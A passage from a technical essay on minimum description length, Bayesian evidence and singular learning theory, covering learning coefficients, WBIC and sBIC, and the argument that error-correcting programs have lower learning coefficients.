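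nats, plus a vanishing error. The additional e appears because the best fit beats the true distribution by about half a nat per parameter, simply by fitting noise. Their conditions include what they call soundness, meaning that parameter values converge exactly when their distributions do. A model in which two distant parameter values give the same distribution is not sound.

The geometric term can distinguish models with the same number of parameters. Grünwald's example is a pair of formulas from psychophysics for how perceived brightness depends on light intensity x. Stevens' model is axᵇ plus noise, and Fechner's is a log(x + b) plus noise. Jay Myung, Vijay Balasubramanian and Mark Pitt generated many samples of four points from Fechner's model and fitted both models to each. Stevens' model still fitted better in 67% of them. It has the larger geometric term, so when the two fit equally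 well, Fechner's has the better MDL score, while their BIC scores are equal.

### Counting the distributions that data can tell apart

In *A Geometric Formulation of Occam's Razor For Inference of Parametric Distributions*, Balasubramanian derives Jeffreys' prior without using codes. He starts by objecting that a uniform prior depends on the choice of parameter. A prior that is uniform over the probability of heads is not uniform over the square of that probability, even though both numbers describe the same coins. He argues that someone who chooses a uniform prior usually wants to treat all distributions alike, however they are labelled.

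To treat distributions equally, we need to decide when two of them count as different. Balasubramanian counts them as different if we can tell from n observations which one produced the data. By Stein's lemma, the chance of mistaking one distribution for the other falls roughly as exp(−n × the divergence between them). Two distributions are therefore hard to distinguish if their divergence is below κ/n, for some small constant κ.

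In a regular model, the parameters that are hard to distinguish from a given w form an ellipsoid with volume proportional to n^(−d/2)/√(det I(w)). Balasubramanian covers the parameter space with these ellipsoids and gives each equal weight. The number needed near w is proportional to n^(d/2) √(det I(w)), so as the ellipsoids shrink, the weights approach Jeffreys' prior. He describes this argument as a construction rather than a derivation.

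The number of ellipsoids is proportional to n^(d/2) ∫ √(det I(w)) dw. Its logarithm has the same two terms as the parametric complexity, up to a constant that depends on how we define "hard to distinguish". So the penalty for a regular model is roughly the number of bits needed to specify one of its distinguishable distributions.

After a hundred tosses of the coin, a difference of 0.01 near a bias of 0.99 is about as easy to detect as a difference of 0.05 near 0.5, because each is about one standard error. Measured in local standard errors, the range from 0 to 1 is 10π ≈ 31.4 units long. If each distinguishable coin takes up √(2π) ≈ 2.5 units, the range holds about 12.5 of them, which is close to the NML sum of 13.2.

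Grünwald makes the count exact for a model with finitely many distributions. If there are M, the NML sum equals M minus the sum, over the distributions, of the probability that another distribution fits data drawn from that one better. With enough independent observations this rarely happens, so the complexity, which is the log of the NML sum, approaches log M.

When the true distribution lies outside the model, the curvature of the excess loss at the best parameter may differ from the Fisher information. Balasubramanian finds that the penalty then gains a term equal to half the log of the ratio of their determinants. This term favours models with many distributions close to the truth over those with one good distribution among many bad ones. He calls the favoured models more "natural".

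The counting argument strongly supports the link between evidence and code length, but it concerns a narrow kind of description. The code identifies a distribution by its position in a list, and every position takes about the same number of bits to specify. A coin with a bias of exactly ½ therefore gets no shorter a code than one with a bias of 0.5137, although a program for the first would be shorter. Within a model, this penalty does not favour functions with low Kolmogorov complexity.

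### Where MDL and Bayes differ

Even in regular models, NML does not correspond to a Bayesian mixture with any fixed prior, because its probabilities depend on how many observations we plan to make. If we plan two coin tosses, NML gives two heads a probability of 0.400. If we plan three, it gives heads on the first two a probability of 0.397. A Bayesian mixture with a fixed prior has to give the same probability in both cases.

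In small samples, NML and Bayes can also differ in how strongly they support a conclusion. For the 60 heads, NML favours the fair coin by 0.82 bits, or odds of 1.8 to 1, while Bayes with a uniform prior gives 1.1 to 1. With large samples, the difference usually stays bounded while the evidence grows. But Grünwald notes that if the data come from outside the model and the model is not an exponential family, NML and Bayes with Jeffreys' prior can differ by a constant even for large n.

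The methods also justify their choices differently. In Bayesian statistics, a prior usually expresses what someone believes. Rissanen thought it was a mistake to assume that any distribution in a model had generated the data, and he treated models as languages for describing regularities. Grünwald accordingly defends preferring simple models as a good strategy when data are scarce, and he thinks this doesn't require believing that the world is simple.

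According to Grünwald and Roos, MDL differs from Bayesian inference mainly in the range of codes it permits. It accepts mixtures, but also codes that no Bayesian prior produces. In some versions of NML, the researcher multiplies the likelihood by a "luckiness function" to specify where in the model they hope to compress well. This function can have an infinite integral, so it need not be a prior.

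Luckiness functions help with a problem that MDL and Bayesian statistics share. If a normal distribution has an unknown mean that could be any real number, the NML integral is infinite, and Jeffreys' prior can't be normalised either. We can restrict the average of the data to a range, but then the complexity depends on that range. For 100 observations with variance 1, it is 6.3 bits for a range of −10 to 10 and 13.0 bits for −1,000 to 1,000. This is much like the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox that Mattei describes for wide priors. One remedy is to state the range first, using a code with shorter codewords for smaller ranges. This makes the description only modestly longer, but, as Grünwald acknowledges, descriptions are now slightly shorter when the mean is near zero.

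MDL needs a similar addition when it compares infinitely many models. Otherwise NML could pick a model built to fit exactly the observed data, like the one for the 100 tosses earlier. Grünwald avoids this by also counting the bits needed to name the model, about 2 log₂ k + 1 for the k-th in the list. These extra bits serve the same purpose as Wrinch and Jeffreys' simplicity postulate. The researcher still has to decide the order of the list.

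### Which part of the argument needs a regular model

Free energy equals code length for every model with a proper prior. The equality requires only that the evidence be a probability distribution over data sets, so it holds even when the Fisher information isn't invertible or different parameters give the same distribution.

*Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (Troiani and Murfet, 2026) extends the equation to computer programs. For each model that a computer can evaluate, with a bounded parameter space and no outcome whose probability comes too close to zero, the paper constructs one program that turns random bits into data. The probability that the program's output begins with a given data set matches the evidence to within a factor of about 5, however large n is. The free energy, plus a constant for describing the model, is therefore an upper bound on the data's code length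 under a universal machine. The bound holds whether or not the model is regular, though other programs may describe the data more briefly.

The separate claim that this length grows by ½ log n per parameter does require regularity. The best grid spacing was 2/√(nI), which is infinite in any direction where the Fisher information I is zero. The ellipsoids of indistinguishable parameters also become infinitely long in that direction. Urdshals and colleagues make the same point about classical MDL in general and construct a different two-part code for singular models.

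With any ordinary prior on a and b, the model that predicts y as a × b × x, plus noise, has a finite free energy that is still the length of a code for the data, but the formula with the geometric term fails. Only the product ab affects the predictions, so the determinant of the Fisher information is zero for every a and b. The integral in the geometric term is therefore also zero, and its logarithm is minus infinity. Stating both a and b to a precision of 1/√n would take about log n nats, while stating their product would take only half as many.

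## Why counting parameters fails in singular models

The penalty for the model a × b × x grows only about half as fast as you would expect from its two parameters. Mixtures, neural networks and many other models behave similarly, so the penalty has to be calculated from a number other than the parameter count.

### How a model becomes singular

A neural network with one hidden unit can predict y as a·tanh(bx) plus noise, where tanh is an S-shaped function that passes through zero, b is the input weight and a is the output weight. If a = 0, the network outputs zero whatever b is, so changing b has no effect on the distribution of y. The row and column for b in the Fisher information matrix are then all zeros, and the matrix has no inverse. The same happens to a when b = 0.

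A network with two hidden units, a₁ tanh(b₁x) + a₂ tanh(b₂x), computes the same function if we swap the units along with their weights. If a single hidden unit generated the data, the larger network can reproduce the true function in infinitely many ways. We can set a₂ = 0 and leave b₂ free, or set b₂ = 0 and leave a₂ free. We can also make the two input weights equal, and then only the sum a₁ + a₂ matters.

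Mixtures have the same problem. Bhattacharya, Pati and Plummer (2020), in *Evidence bounds in singular models*, consider a model that draws each observation from a standard normal distribution with probability α, and otherwise from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. If μ = 0, the components coincide and α has no effect. If α = 1, the second component never occurs and μ has no effect. All these parameter values give the standard normal distribution.

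A model can be singular even when every parameter value gives a different distribution. If each observation is normal with mean w³ and variance 1, the Fisher information is 9w⁴, which is zero at w = 0.

Singular models are common. Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, lists neural networks, mixtures, Bayesian networks and hidden Markov models as examples. He adds that a model designed to extract hidden structure from data naturally becomes singular.

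### Which step of the Laplace approximation breaks

The symmetry from swapping hidden units does not by itself make parameter counting fail. A network with ten hidden units has 10! = 3,628,800 orderings of them, so the likelihood has at least that many equally high peaks. If the Fisher information is invertible at each peak, we can apply the Laplace approximation to one peak and multiply by the number of peaks. This adds 15.1 nats to the log evidence at every sample size, but the coefficient of log n is still d/2.

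When a continuous line of parameters fits the data equally well, the likelihood stays high along the whole line, so we can't restrict the integral to a small neighbourhood of the best fit ŵ. The quadratic approximation is also flat along the line, which makes the Gaussian integral infinite.

If the good parameters form a smooth curve and the fit worsens quadratically on either side, we can repair the derivation by counting only the directions that aren't flat. For the model a × b × x with a true product of 1, the good parameters lie on the smooth curve ab = 1, so one direction counts and the penalty is ½ log n.

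The repair fails where two such lines cross. For the network f(x) = a tanh(bx), with a true output of zero and x uniform between 0 and 1, the excess loss near the origin is about a²b²/6, which is zero on the lines a = 0 and b = 0. The curvature across the line a = 0 is b²/3, which falls to zero toward the crossing, so no single quadratic describes the excess loss there.

### Measuring volume instead

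To find what replaces d/2, we can go back to the integral. Relative to the likelihood at a best parameter w₀, the evidence is roughly

∫ φ(w) exp(−nK(w)) dw.

Parameters w whose excess loss K(w) is well below 1/n contribute almost their full prior weight to the integral, and those with K(w) well above 1/n contribute almost nothing. The integral is therefore close to the prior probability that K(w) < 1/n, up to a constant factor. The important quantity is the rate at which this probability shrinks as n grows.

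Write V(ε) for the prior probability that K(w) < ε. For a wide class of models, as ε goes to zero,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, which algebraic geometers call the real log canonical threshold. The whole number m is its multiplicity, and c is a constant. If we set ε = 1/n and take the negative logarithm, we get a penalty of λ log n − (m−1) log log n, plus a constant.

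In a regular model, the parameters with K < ε form an ellipsoid with volume proportional to ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2 and m = 1.

If K = w², the condition K < ε means |w| < √ε, so λ = ½. If K = w⁴, the same condition means |w| < ε^(1/4), so λ = ¼. A normal distribution with mean w² and variance 1 has an excess loss of w⁴/2 when the true mean is zero, so λ is again ¼.

If K = a²b², then K < ε when |ab| < √ε. With a uniform prior on the unit square, the area of this region is exactly √ε (1 + ½ log 1/ε), so λ = ½ and m = 2. The logarithm comes from the region's two thin arms along the axes.

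| Excess loss, uniform prior on 0 to 1 | V(0.01) | V(0.0001) | V(0.000001) | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 1/2 | 1 |
| w⁴ | 0.32 | 0.1 | 0.032 | 1/4 | 1 |
| a² + b² | 0.0079 | 0.000079 | 0.00000079 | 1 | 1 |
| a²b² | 0.33 | 0.056 | 0.0079 | 1/2 | 2 |

The models in the last two rows both have two parameters, but at ε = 0.000001 the singular model has about 10,000 times as much prior volume near the truth as the other.

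Bhattacharya and colleagues derive a general rule for products of powers using only elementary probability. Suppose the excess loss K is a product of terms u_j^(2k_j), with each u_j between 0 and 1, and the prior density is proportional to a product of terms u_j^(h_j). Then −log K is a sum of independent exponential random variables with rates (h_j + 1)/(2k_j), and K is below ε when this sum exceeds log(1/ε).

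A very long total wait most likely comes from the coordinate with the slowest rate, so λ is the smallest rate and m is the number of coordinates that share it. For a²b⁴ with a uniform prior, the rates are ½ and ¼, so λ = ¼, the same as for b⁴ alone. The parameter a therefore adds nothing to the leading penalty. For the network a tanh(bx) with a true output of zero, both rates are ½, so its two parameters together have the same leading penalty as one parameter in a regular model.

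### The penalty depends on the truth

One example is a model with two inputs and two outputs that multiplies the inputs by a 2 × 2 matrix and adds normal noise. The matrix is the outer product of two vectors u and v, so its entries are u₁v₁, u₁v₂, u₂v₁ and u₂v₂. The model has four parameters, so d/2 = 2.

Suppose first that the true matrix is zero. With standard normal inputs and unit noise, the excess loss is ½|u|²|v|², where |u| is the length of u. The probability that |u| is below r is proportional to r², because u has two coordinates. The probability that |u|² is below ε is therefore proportional to ε, so the rate for |u|² is 1. The rate for |v|² is also 1, so λ = 1 and m = 2.

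Now suppose the true matrix has rank one, meaning that it is a non-zero outer product. We can multiply u by any non-zero constant and divide v by the same constant without changing the matrix, so the good parameters lie on smooth curves. The fit worsens quadratically in the other three directions, which gives λ = 3/2 and m = 1.

With 1,000 observations, counting parameters gives a penalty of 2 log n = 13.8 nats. The leading terms of the actual penalty come to 10.4 nats if the truth has rank one and 5.0 nats if it is zero. So even with a fixed prior, the complexity penalty depends on the truth as well as the model.

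Drton and Plummer list the values for a larger example, a regression with five outputs and three inputs. The coefficient matrix is a product of two smaller matrices, which limits its rank. Miki Aoyagi and Sumio Watanabe calculated the learning coefficients in 2005.

| Highest rank the model allows | d/2 | λ, true rank 0 | λ, true rank 1 | λ, true rank 2 | λ, true rank 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
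| 1 | 4 | 3/2 | 7/2 | | |
| 2 | 8 | 3 | 9/2 | 6 | |
| 3 | 12 | 9/2 | 11/2 | 13/2 | 15/2 |

Statisticians who use the BIC here usually count the dimension of the set of matrices the model can produce, rather than the raw parameters. This gives the right λ when the true rank is the highest the model allows, but a λ that is too large when the true rank is lower. For example, if the true rank is 1, the rank-3 model's penalty should exceed the rank-1 model's by 2 log n, but under the BIC it exceeds it by 4 log n.

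In the mixture of two normal distributions that Drton and Plummer simulated, the learning coefficient also depends on the distribution that generated the data. It is 3/2, half the model's three parameters, when the data come from two distinct components, and 3/4 when they come from a single normal distribution. In the single-normal case, twice the log evidence should fall by 1.5 for each unit increase in log n, and in the simulation it fell by 1.62.

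### Watanabe's theorem

The argument from volume ignored the randomness of the data. Watanabe's theorem includes it:

Fₙ = nLₙ(w₀) + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + O_p(1).

Here Lₙ(w) is the average loss per observation, which is the negative log likelihood divided by n. The last term is a random quantity that stays bounded in probability as n grows. With a positive prior, λ is a rational number no larger than d/2, so the leading penalty is never larger than the parameter count implies.

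The formula uses the loss at w₀, while the BIC uses the loss at the best fit ŵ. In a regular model that contains the true distribution, the gap averages only half a nat per parameter. Watanabe warns that it can be much larger in singular models, so we can't swap one loss for the other. Drton and Plummer note that in normal mixtures with unbounded means, the gap grows at the rate of log log n.

The proof relies on resolution of singularities, a theorem from algebraic geometry that Heisuke Hironaka published in 1964. We can find λ when K is a product of powers, but most excess losses don't have that form. The theorem guarantees that we can cover the region near the good parameters with finitely many patches, each with new coordinates in which K does have that form.

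The regular case K = a² + b² shows how a change of coordinates works. Substituting b = ta gives K = a²(1 + t²). The factor 1 + t² is never zero, so it doesn't affect the exponent. The substitution stretches areas by a factor of |a|, which acts like a prior density proportional to |a|. The rate for a is therefore (1 + 1)/2 = 1, which equals d/2, as it should in a regular model. A second patch, with a = sb, covers the directions the first one misses.

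Watanabe works through a neural network with three parameters and K = (ab + c)² + a²b⁴. His change of coordinates needs four patches. In one of them, K becomes a²b⁴ times a factor that is never zero, and the change of coordinates scales volumes by |a|b². The rates in this patch are 1 for a and 3/4 for b. The patch with the lowest rate determines λ because its volume shrinks most slowly. No other patch has a rate below 3/4, so λ = 3/4, half of what the parameter count gives.

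The new coordinates also make it possible to bound the effect of random noise. If K = u² on a patch, the log-likelihood gap between w₀ and the parameter at u is nu² − √n u ξ, where ξ is a random term that stays bounded. When the excess loss u² is about 1/n, √n u is about 1, so the noise changes the evidence only by a bounded factor.

Among other conditions, the theorem requires that the set of parameters be bounded and that the log likelihood be analytic in w, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. Networks built from ReLU units don't meet the analytic condition as stated, because a ReLU's output has a sharp corner at zero.

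The prior must be smooth and positive near the best parameters for λ to depend only on the excess loss. Watanabe also allows priors that reach zero in an analytic way, but these can change λ. According to Drton and Plummer, λ may then exceed d/2. They mention Jeffreys' prior, which is zero wherever the Fisher information isn't invertible.

The remaining condition is relatively finite variance. Let f be the log of the ratio of an observation's probability under w₀ to its probability under w. The average of f is K(w). The condition requires that, near the best parameters, K(w) is at least some fixed positive multiple of the average of f². This holds automatically if the model contains the true distribution or is regular, but it can fail otherwise.

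If a coin is fair, two models that give heads probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, respectively, have the same excess loss. But after 10,000 tosses, the difference between their log likelihoods has a standard deviation of about 41 nats. This standard deviation grows like √n, so a random term of that size would eventually exceed any fixed multiple of log n.

### Prediction error

The learning coefficient also determines how well the posterior predicts. The Bayesian prediction averages p(x|w) over the posterior, and the probability it gives to the next observation is Zₙ₊₁/Zₙ. Its loss is therefore Fₙ₊₁ − Fₙ. On average, the first term of Watanabe's formula contributes the loss of the best parameter, and the second contributes λ log(n+1) − λ log n, which is about λ/n. The expected excess loss of the Bayesian prediction is therefore

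λ/n,

to leading order. A regular model has an expected error of d/(2n), which matches the earlier calculation of 1/(2i) nats per parameter after i observations.

This subtraction is not a full proof, because the bounded term could also change between n and n + 1. Watanabe's 2009 textbook gives the missing argument.

For the 2 × 2 matrix model with a true matrix of zero, the expected error after 1,000 observations is about 0.001 nats, half what the parameter count implies. This holds for predictions averaged over the posterior, but not necessarily for predictions from a single fitted set of parameter values.

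### Regions that compete within one model

The evidence of a model is an integral over its parameters, so we can split the parameter space into regions and add up their contributions. The posterior probability of each region is proportional to its contribution. Watanabe's formula applies to each region separately, with that region's own best loss and learning coefficient. The learning coefficient of a small neighbourhood of one parameter is called the local learning coefficient, or LLC. The learning coefficient of the whole model is the smallest LLC among its best parameters.

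Jin (2026), in *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives*, considers regions that fit equally well. He proves that the posterior concentrates on the best-fitting parameters with the lowest LLC. In his example, a worker with a disappointing career tries to explain it by her ability q and her circumstances c, each between 0 and 1. The excess loss is

K = ½q² [(c − d)² + (q − c)²],

where d is a constant between 0 and 1. It is zero if q = 0, whatever c is, and also at the single point q = c = d. The worker can conclude either that she has no ability, or that she has some and her circumstances exactly cancel it.

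Near the line q = 0, the parameters with K < ε form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so the LLC is ½. Near the point, they form a disc whose area is proportional to ε, so the LLC is 1. Both explanations fit perfectly, but the odds in favour of the line grow like √n, where n is the number of observations. After 10,000 observations, the odds are about 100 to 1, apart from a constant factor.

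Jin separates two influences on the LLC: the number of exact coincidences an explanation requires (one for the line, two for the point) and how quickly the fit worsens when a coincidence fails. A coincidence adds 1/2 to the LLC if the fit worsens quadratically, but only 1/6 if it worsens with the sixth power of the deviation. Two coincidences of the second kind give an LLC of 1/3, so the posterior would prefer them to one of the first kind, even though they take more conditions to write down.

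In most of Jin's analysis, the competing parameters all give the same distribution for the data, so the choice between them doesn't affect predictions of more such data. The choice matters when someone uses the parameters for another purpose. For example, the worker's two explanations imply different outcomes if her circumstances improved.

The trade-off is different when one region fits better. Suppose region A has a lower loss than region B by ΔL nats per observation, but a learning coefficient that is higher by Δλ. Ignoring the smaller terms, the free energy of A minus that of B is

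−n ΔL + Δλ log n.

B fits worse but has a smaller learning coefficient, so the posterior favors it as long as n/log n is below Δλ/ΔL, where Δλ is the gap in learning coefficient and ΔL is the gap in loss. If Δλ is 10 and ΔL is 0.001, the preference reverses when n = 10,000 log n, at about 117,000 observations.

| Observations | Cost to B of its worse fit, in nats | Cost to A of its higher λ, in nats | Preferred region |
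|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 92 | B, by 82 |
| 50,000 | 50 | 108 | B, by 58 |
| 117,000 | 117 | 117 | neither |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 138 | A, by 862 |

The switch happens over a small number of observations relative to the size of the data set. Near the crossover, 5,000 more observations change the log odds by about 4.6 nats, which multiplies the odds by about 100.

If the bounded terms favour B by 10 nats, the crossover comes about 11,000 observations later. Sampling noise can also move it. If A contains the true distribution, the difference in fit at n = 117,000 has a standard deviation of about 15 nats, enough to shift the crossover by roughly 17,000 observations.

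So a Bayesian who uses one fixed model can still move from a simpler solution, meaning one with a lower λ, to a more complex one as data accumulate. Whether gradient descent, the usual method of training networks, makes the same shift is a separate question.

### How statisticians use the theory

Using λ to choose between models is circular, because λ depends on the true distribution. To know the right penalty for a rank-3 model, we need the true rank, which is what we were trying to find. Plugging in an estimated matrix doesn't help, because it almost never has exactly rank 1, even when the true matrix does. We would nearly always get the largest λ for the model.

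Watanabe's solution is the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion, or WBIC. It flattens the posterior by raising the likelihood to the power β = 1/log n, then averages nLₙ(w) over it. The volume law explains why this works. When m = 1, the prior density of the excess loss K at a value ε near zero is proportional to ε^(λ−1). Multiplying this density by exp(−βnε) gives a gamma distribution with mean λ/(βn). The average of nK is therefore λ/β, which equals λ log n.

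We can calculate the WBIC from a single run of a standard sampling program without knowing λ. Averages at two values of β also give an estimate of λ. Later researchers have developed ways to estimate the LLC in large networks. But the WBIC has a random error that grows like √(log n) in some singular models. If the model contains the true distribution, the standard deviation of this error is at most about √(½λ log n), which is 6.8 nats for λ = 10 and n = 10,000.

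Drton and Plummer's singular BIC (sBIC) has bounded error but requires known learning coefficients. For each model, they calculate one approximate evidence for every smaller model that might contain the truth, then average these approximations, weighting each by the smaller model's posterior probability. Those probabilities depend on the evidences they want to find, so they solve a system of equations, starting with the smallest model and solving one quadratic equation for each larger one.

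Suppose a rank-one 2 × 2 matrix fits 1,000 observations better than the zero matrix by 6 nats. The BIC, with a penalty of 3/2 log n, favours the zero matrix by 78 to 1. If we calculated the penalty assuming that the true matrix is zero, the rank-one model would be favoured by 2.8 to 1. The sBIC combines the two penalties and favours the rank-one model by 1.2 to 1.

The sBIC is only useful where someone has worked out the learning coefficients. Drton, Gross and colleagues (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory for Factor Analysis*, did so for factor analysis, a standard method that explains correlations among p observed variables by a few hidden factors. If the model has k factors and the truth has r, they prove that

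λ = [p(k + 2) + r(p − k + 1)]/4 and m = 1.

For a three-factor model of ten variables, λ is 18.5 if there are really three factors, 14.5 if there is one and 12.5 if there are none. The BIC uses 18.5 in each case. With 500 observations and one true factor, it therefore penalises the three-factor model by 25 nats too much. These values of λ hold for typical covariance matrices with the given number of factors. In the one-factor model, Drton and colleagues found special cases where λ is even lower.

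*Evidence Slopes and Effective Dimension in Singular Linear Models* (Rao, 2026) checks the theory on simulated regressions for which the exact evidence is available. Each regression has six parameters, but only r combinations of them affect the predictions. The learning coefficient is then r/2, so the BIC's estimate of the log evidence should fall a further (6 − r)/2 below the exact value for each unit increase in log n.

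| Combinations that matter, r | Predicted slope of the BIC's error | Simulated slope | Simulated slope using λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.5 | −2.50 | 0.01 |
| 3 | −1.5 | −1.49 | 0.01 |
| 5 | −0.5 | −0.44 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

This confirms the theory only in its easiest case, where the good parameters form a flat surface with no crossings. The mixture simulations are a harder test.

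### What the bounded term can hide

The bounded term in Watanabe's formula doesn't shrink as n grows, and log n grows very slowly, only doubling from 6.9 to 13.8 between a thousand observations and a million. At n = 1,000, a difference of ½ between two learning coefficients contributes 3.5 nats, which the bounded term can easily outweigh.

Rao gives an example of such a constant, comparing two ways of writing the same three-dimensional model, one with three columns of coefficients and one with six. The exact log evidences were −297.53 and −297.76, so the extra columns hardly changed the evidence. The approximation based on λ gave −293.80 for both, correctly showing that the two versions are almost equivalent but overestimating each evidence by a factor of at least 40. The BIC gave −293.80 and −301.75, which wrongly favours the three-column version by about 2,800 to 1.

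The Laplace approximation gives the constant for regular models. For singular models, Drton and Plummer describe the constant as very hard to estimate and know of no successful higher-order approximation in the cases statisticians care about. Bhattacharya and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds that hold at finite n, but these bounds also contain unspecified constants.

Estimates of λ also converge slowly. In *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds*, Imai (2019) tested his estimator on a mixture of two normal distributions, using data simulated from only one, a case where λ is exactly 0.75. The estimates averaged 0.835 with 50 observations and 0.764 with 1,000. Estimates from individual data sets had a standard deviation of about 0.14 at both sizes.

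The bounded term is most misleading when the truth is close to a singularity but not on it. In the normal distribution with mean w² and variance 1, λ is ¼ if the true w is 0. If the true w is 0.1, the mean is 0.01 and λ is ½, because the fit worsens quadratically near w = 0.1. But a thousand observations can hardly distinguish a mean of 0.01 from zero. If we ignore sampling noise and use a uniform prior on w from 0 to 1, the free energy at n = 1,000 rises by about 0.21 for each unit increase in log n, which is close to the singular value of ¼. By n = 1,000,000, there is enough data to detect the difference, and the slope has reached 0.50.

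A nearly singular truth has almost the same effect on the evidence as an exactly singular one until the sample is large enough to reveal the difference. This matters because, under a smooth prior on the parameters, the models that Drton and Plummer consider give zero probability to the set of truths where λ is unusually low. Near-singularity probably helps explain why, in simulations that Drton and Plummer cite, the BIC tends to choose ranks that are too small. A weak second component makes a rank-2 truth look like a rank-1 truth, and the BIC then penalises the rank-2 model too heavily.

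## The view that simplicity is not shortness

Jin showed that the posterior can prefer an explanation that takes more conditions to write down, if small departures from those conditions do little harm. In March 2024 the mathematician Daniel Murfet made a similar argument about computer programs. He accepted that the posterior tends to favour programs with fewer working parts, but argued that in singular models a program can also have a lower learning coefficient λ because it recovers from errors as it runs. The posterior may therefore prefer a program that corrects its errors to one that is equally long and accurate but does not.

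Murfet and Troiani (2025), in *Programs as Singularities*, develop the argument in full.

### Programs with reading errors

A Turing machine is an idealised computer that moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. At each moment it is in one of a fixed number of states. Its program is a table with a row for each combination of current symbol and state. Each row gives the symbol to write, the next state, and the direction to move (left, right or neither). A universal machine can run any such program by looking up the rows on a separate description tape.

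In Murfet and Troiani's setting, a learner must infer an unknown program from a set of inputs and the program's answer to each, accept or reject, after a fixed number of steps. Exact programs are isolated points with no volume around them to measure, so Murfet and Troiani allow the universal machine to misread the description tape. Each table entry becomes a probability distribution over possible entries, and the machine samples from it anew each time it reads the entry. An ordinary program is the special case in which every error has probability zero.

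The error probabilities are the coordinates of the parameter w. With three tape symbols and two states, the table has six rows. Each row can go wrong in five ways (two wrong symbols, one wrong state and two wrong directions), so w has 30 coordinates.

The noise affects only the reading of the program, not the inputs. Every program fills a table of the same size, so all programs have the same literal length. A "short" program here is one whose table has many entries that never affect the answer.

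### What one symbol costs

Suppose a program answers every input correctly, but the machine now misreads one of the program's symbols with probability ε at each reading, always as the same wrong value. The rest of the table is exact. (We now write δ for the loss threshold, which was ε in the last section.) Murfet measures the damage by H, the average over inputs of the squared probability of a wrong answer.

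If the program never uses the symbol, H is zero for every ε, and the symbol adds nothing to λ. If the program reads it once and a misreading always flips the answer, then H = ε². In that case H < δ when ε < √δ, so the symbol adds ½ to λ.

Now suppose the program reads the same symbol three times and takes a majority vote. The answer is wrong only if at least two readings are wrong, which has probability

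3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³ = 3ε² − 2ε³.

For small ε, H is about 9ε⁴. The values of ε with H < δ fill an interval whose length is proportional to δ^(1/4), so the symbol adds only ¼. Keeping H below one in a million requires an ε below 0.001 if the symbol is read once, but only below about 0.018 with the vote.

| Readings | Errors corrected, s | Probability of a wrong answer | Cost in λ | Murfet's 2024 bound, 1/(s+2) |
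|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | ε | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1 | 3ε² − 2ε³ | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| 5 | 2 | 10ε³ − 15ε⁴ + 6ε⁵ | 1/6 | 1/4 |

The last column comes from a general result in Murfet's original argument. If a program gives the right answer despite any s misreadings of a symbol, that symbol contributes at most 1/(s+2). This bound is correct but loose. His proof writes each coefficient in the expansion of H as a sum of products of two derivatives, and every derivative of order s or lower is zero. He used this to show that H has no terms up to order s+1. But two orders that sum to at most 2s+1 can't both exceed s, so H has no terms up to order 2s+1. The contribution is then at most 1/(2(s+1)), which matches the table. The bound in the 2025 paper has this form.

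### When squared error can replace the excess loss

Watanabe's formula uses the excess loss K, here a Kullback-Leibler divergence, rather than H. The two give the same λ if, near the program, each is at most a constant multiple of the other. This condition fails if the true answers are certain, because a program that errs with probability p then has K = −log(1 − p), which is about p rather than p². A symbol read once would add 1 to λ, and the vote would reduce this to ½.

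Murfet and Troiani avoid the problem by adding a little noise to both the true answers and the model's. With probability μ, they replace an answer with a fair coin toss. Even the true distribution now produces some wrong answers, and K is about p²/μ when p is much smaller than μ. H and K therefore have the same learning coefficient for any fixed μ above zero.

They suggest that μ could be so small that nobody would notice the noise in an experiment. But such an experiment would also have too few observations for the squared-error learning coefficients to apply. If n is well below 1/μ, the parameters that dominate the evidence have error probabilities well above μ, where K is still about p. With μ at one in a million, the coefficients of ½ and ¼ describe the evidence only once there are far more than a million observations. Before that, the evidence behaves as if they were 1 and ½. The vote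 halves the coefficient in both cases, so Murfet's qualitative point still holds.

### Protecting a whole program

Suppose a program uses k such symbols, and misreading any of them makes the run fail. If S is the sum of their error probabilities, a run fails with probability about S. The region where S < √δ has a volume proportional to δ^(k/2), so λ = k/2. If the machine instead runs the program three times and takes a majority vote, the answer is wrong with probability about 3S². S then only has to be below a multiple of δ^(1/4), so λ falls to k/4.

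Murfet and Troiani prove a bound that covers this case. Choose a set of d_J possible errors and suppose the program still answers correctly whenever at most C of them occur, in any combination. If the rest of the table is exact, then

λ ≤ d_J / (2(C + 1)).

We can see why from the volume of the region H < δ. A wrong answer requires at least C + 1 misreadings, so if every error probability is below r, H is at most a constant times r^(2(C+1)). The region therefore contains a box whose sides in d_J directions are proportional to δ^(1/(2(C+1))).

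The rest of the table has to be exact because no program can correct every error. The machine's final state is its answer, so if it misreads the entry that sets this state on the last step, no steps remain to correct the mistake.

The worked example is a program that accepts a string if it contains the letter A. It runs for two steps on the six strings of one or two letters made from A and B. Of the 30 possible errors, 24 never change an answer when they occur alone, so together they add at most 24/4 = 6 to λ. Each of the other six can change an answer by itself and adds at most ½. By the same volume argument, λ for the whole program is at most 6 + 3 = 9, whereas counting coordinates would give 30/2 = 15.

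None of the 24 harmless errors involves a vote. Some are in rows that the program never reaches, and others change something that no longer affects the answer. For example, once the program has found an A, it stays there in the accept state, so it never uses the row for B in that state. But if it mistakenly writes B over the A, its next step uses that row, and a second error there can change the answer to reject. The learning coefficient depends on how many errors must coincide to change the answer, not on whether the protection comes from a correction routine or from code that the program rarely needs.

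The six harmful errors also show why we can't always read λ from the curvature of H. Three of them matter only for the input BA, where their effects are proportional to one another, so the matrix of second derivatives has rank 4 instead of 6. The six errors still add 3 to λ, rather than 4/2 = 2, because moving along the two extra flat directions would require a negative probability of error. As Murfet and Troiani note, these directions point outside the parameter space, so they add no volume.

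### Whether correction pays for itself

A correction routine needs extra instructions, which the machine can also misread. If the routine adds r symbols and each adds the full ½ to λ, a vote over three runs changes λ from k/2 to k/4 + r/2. This is an improvement only if r is less than k/2.

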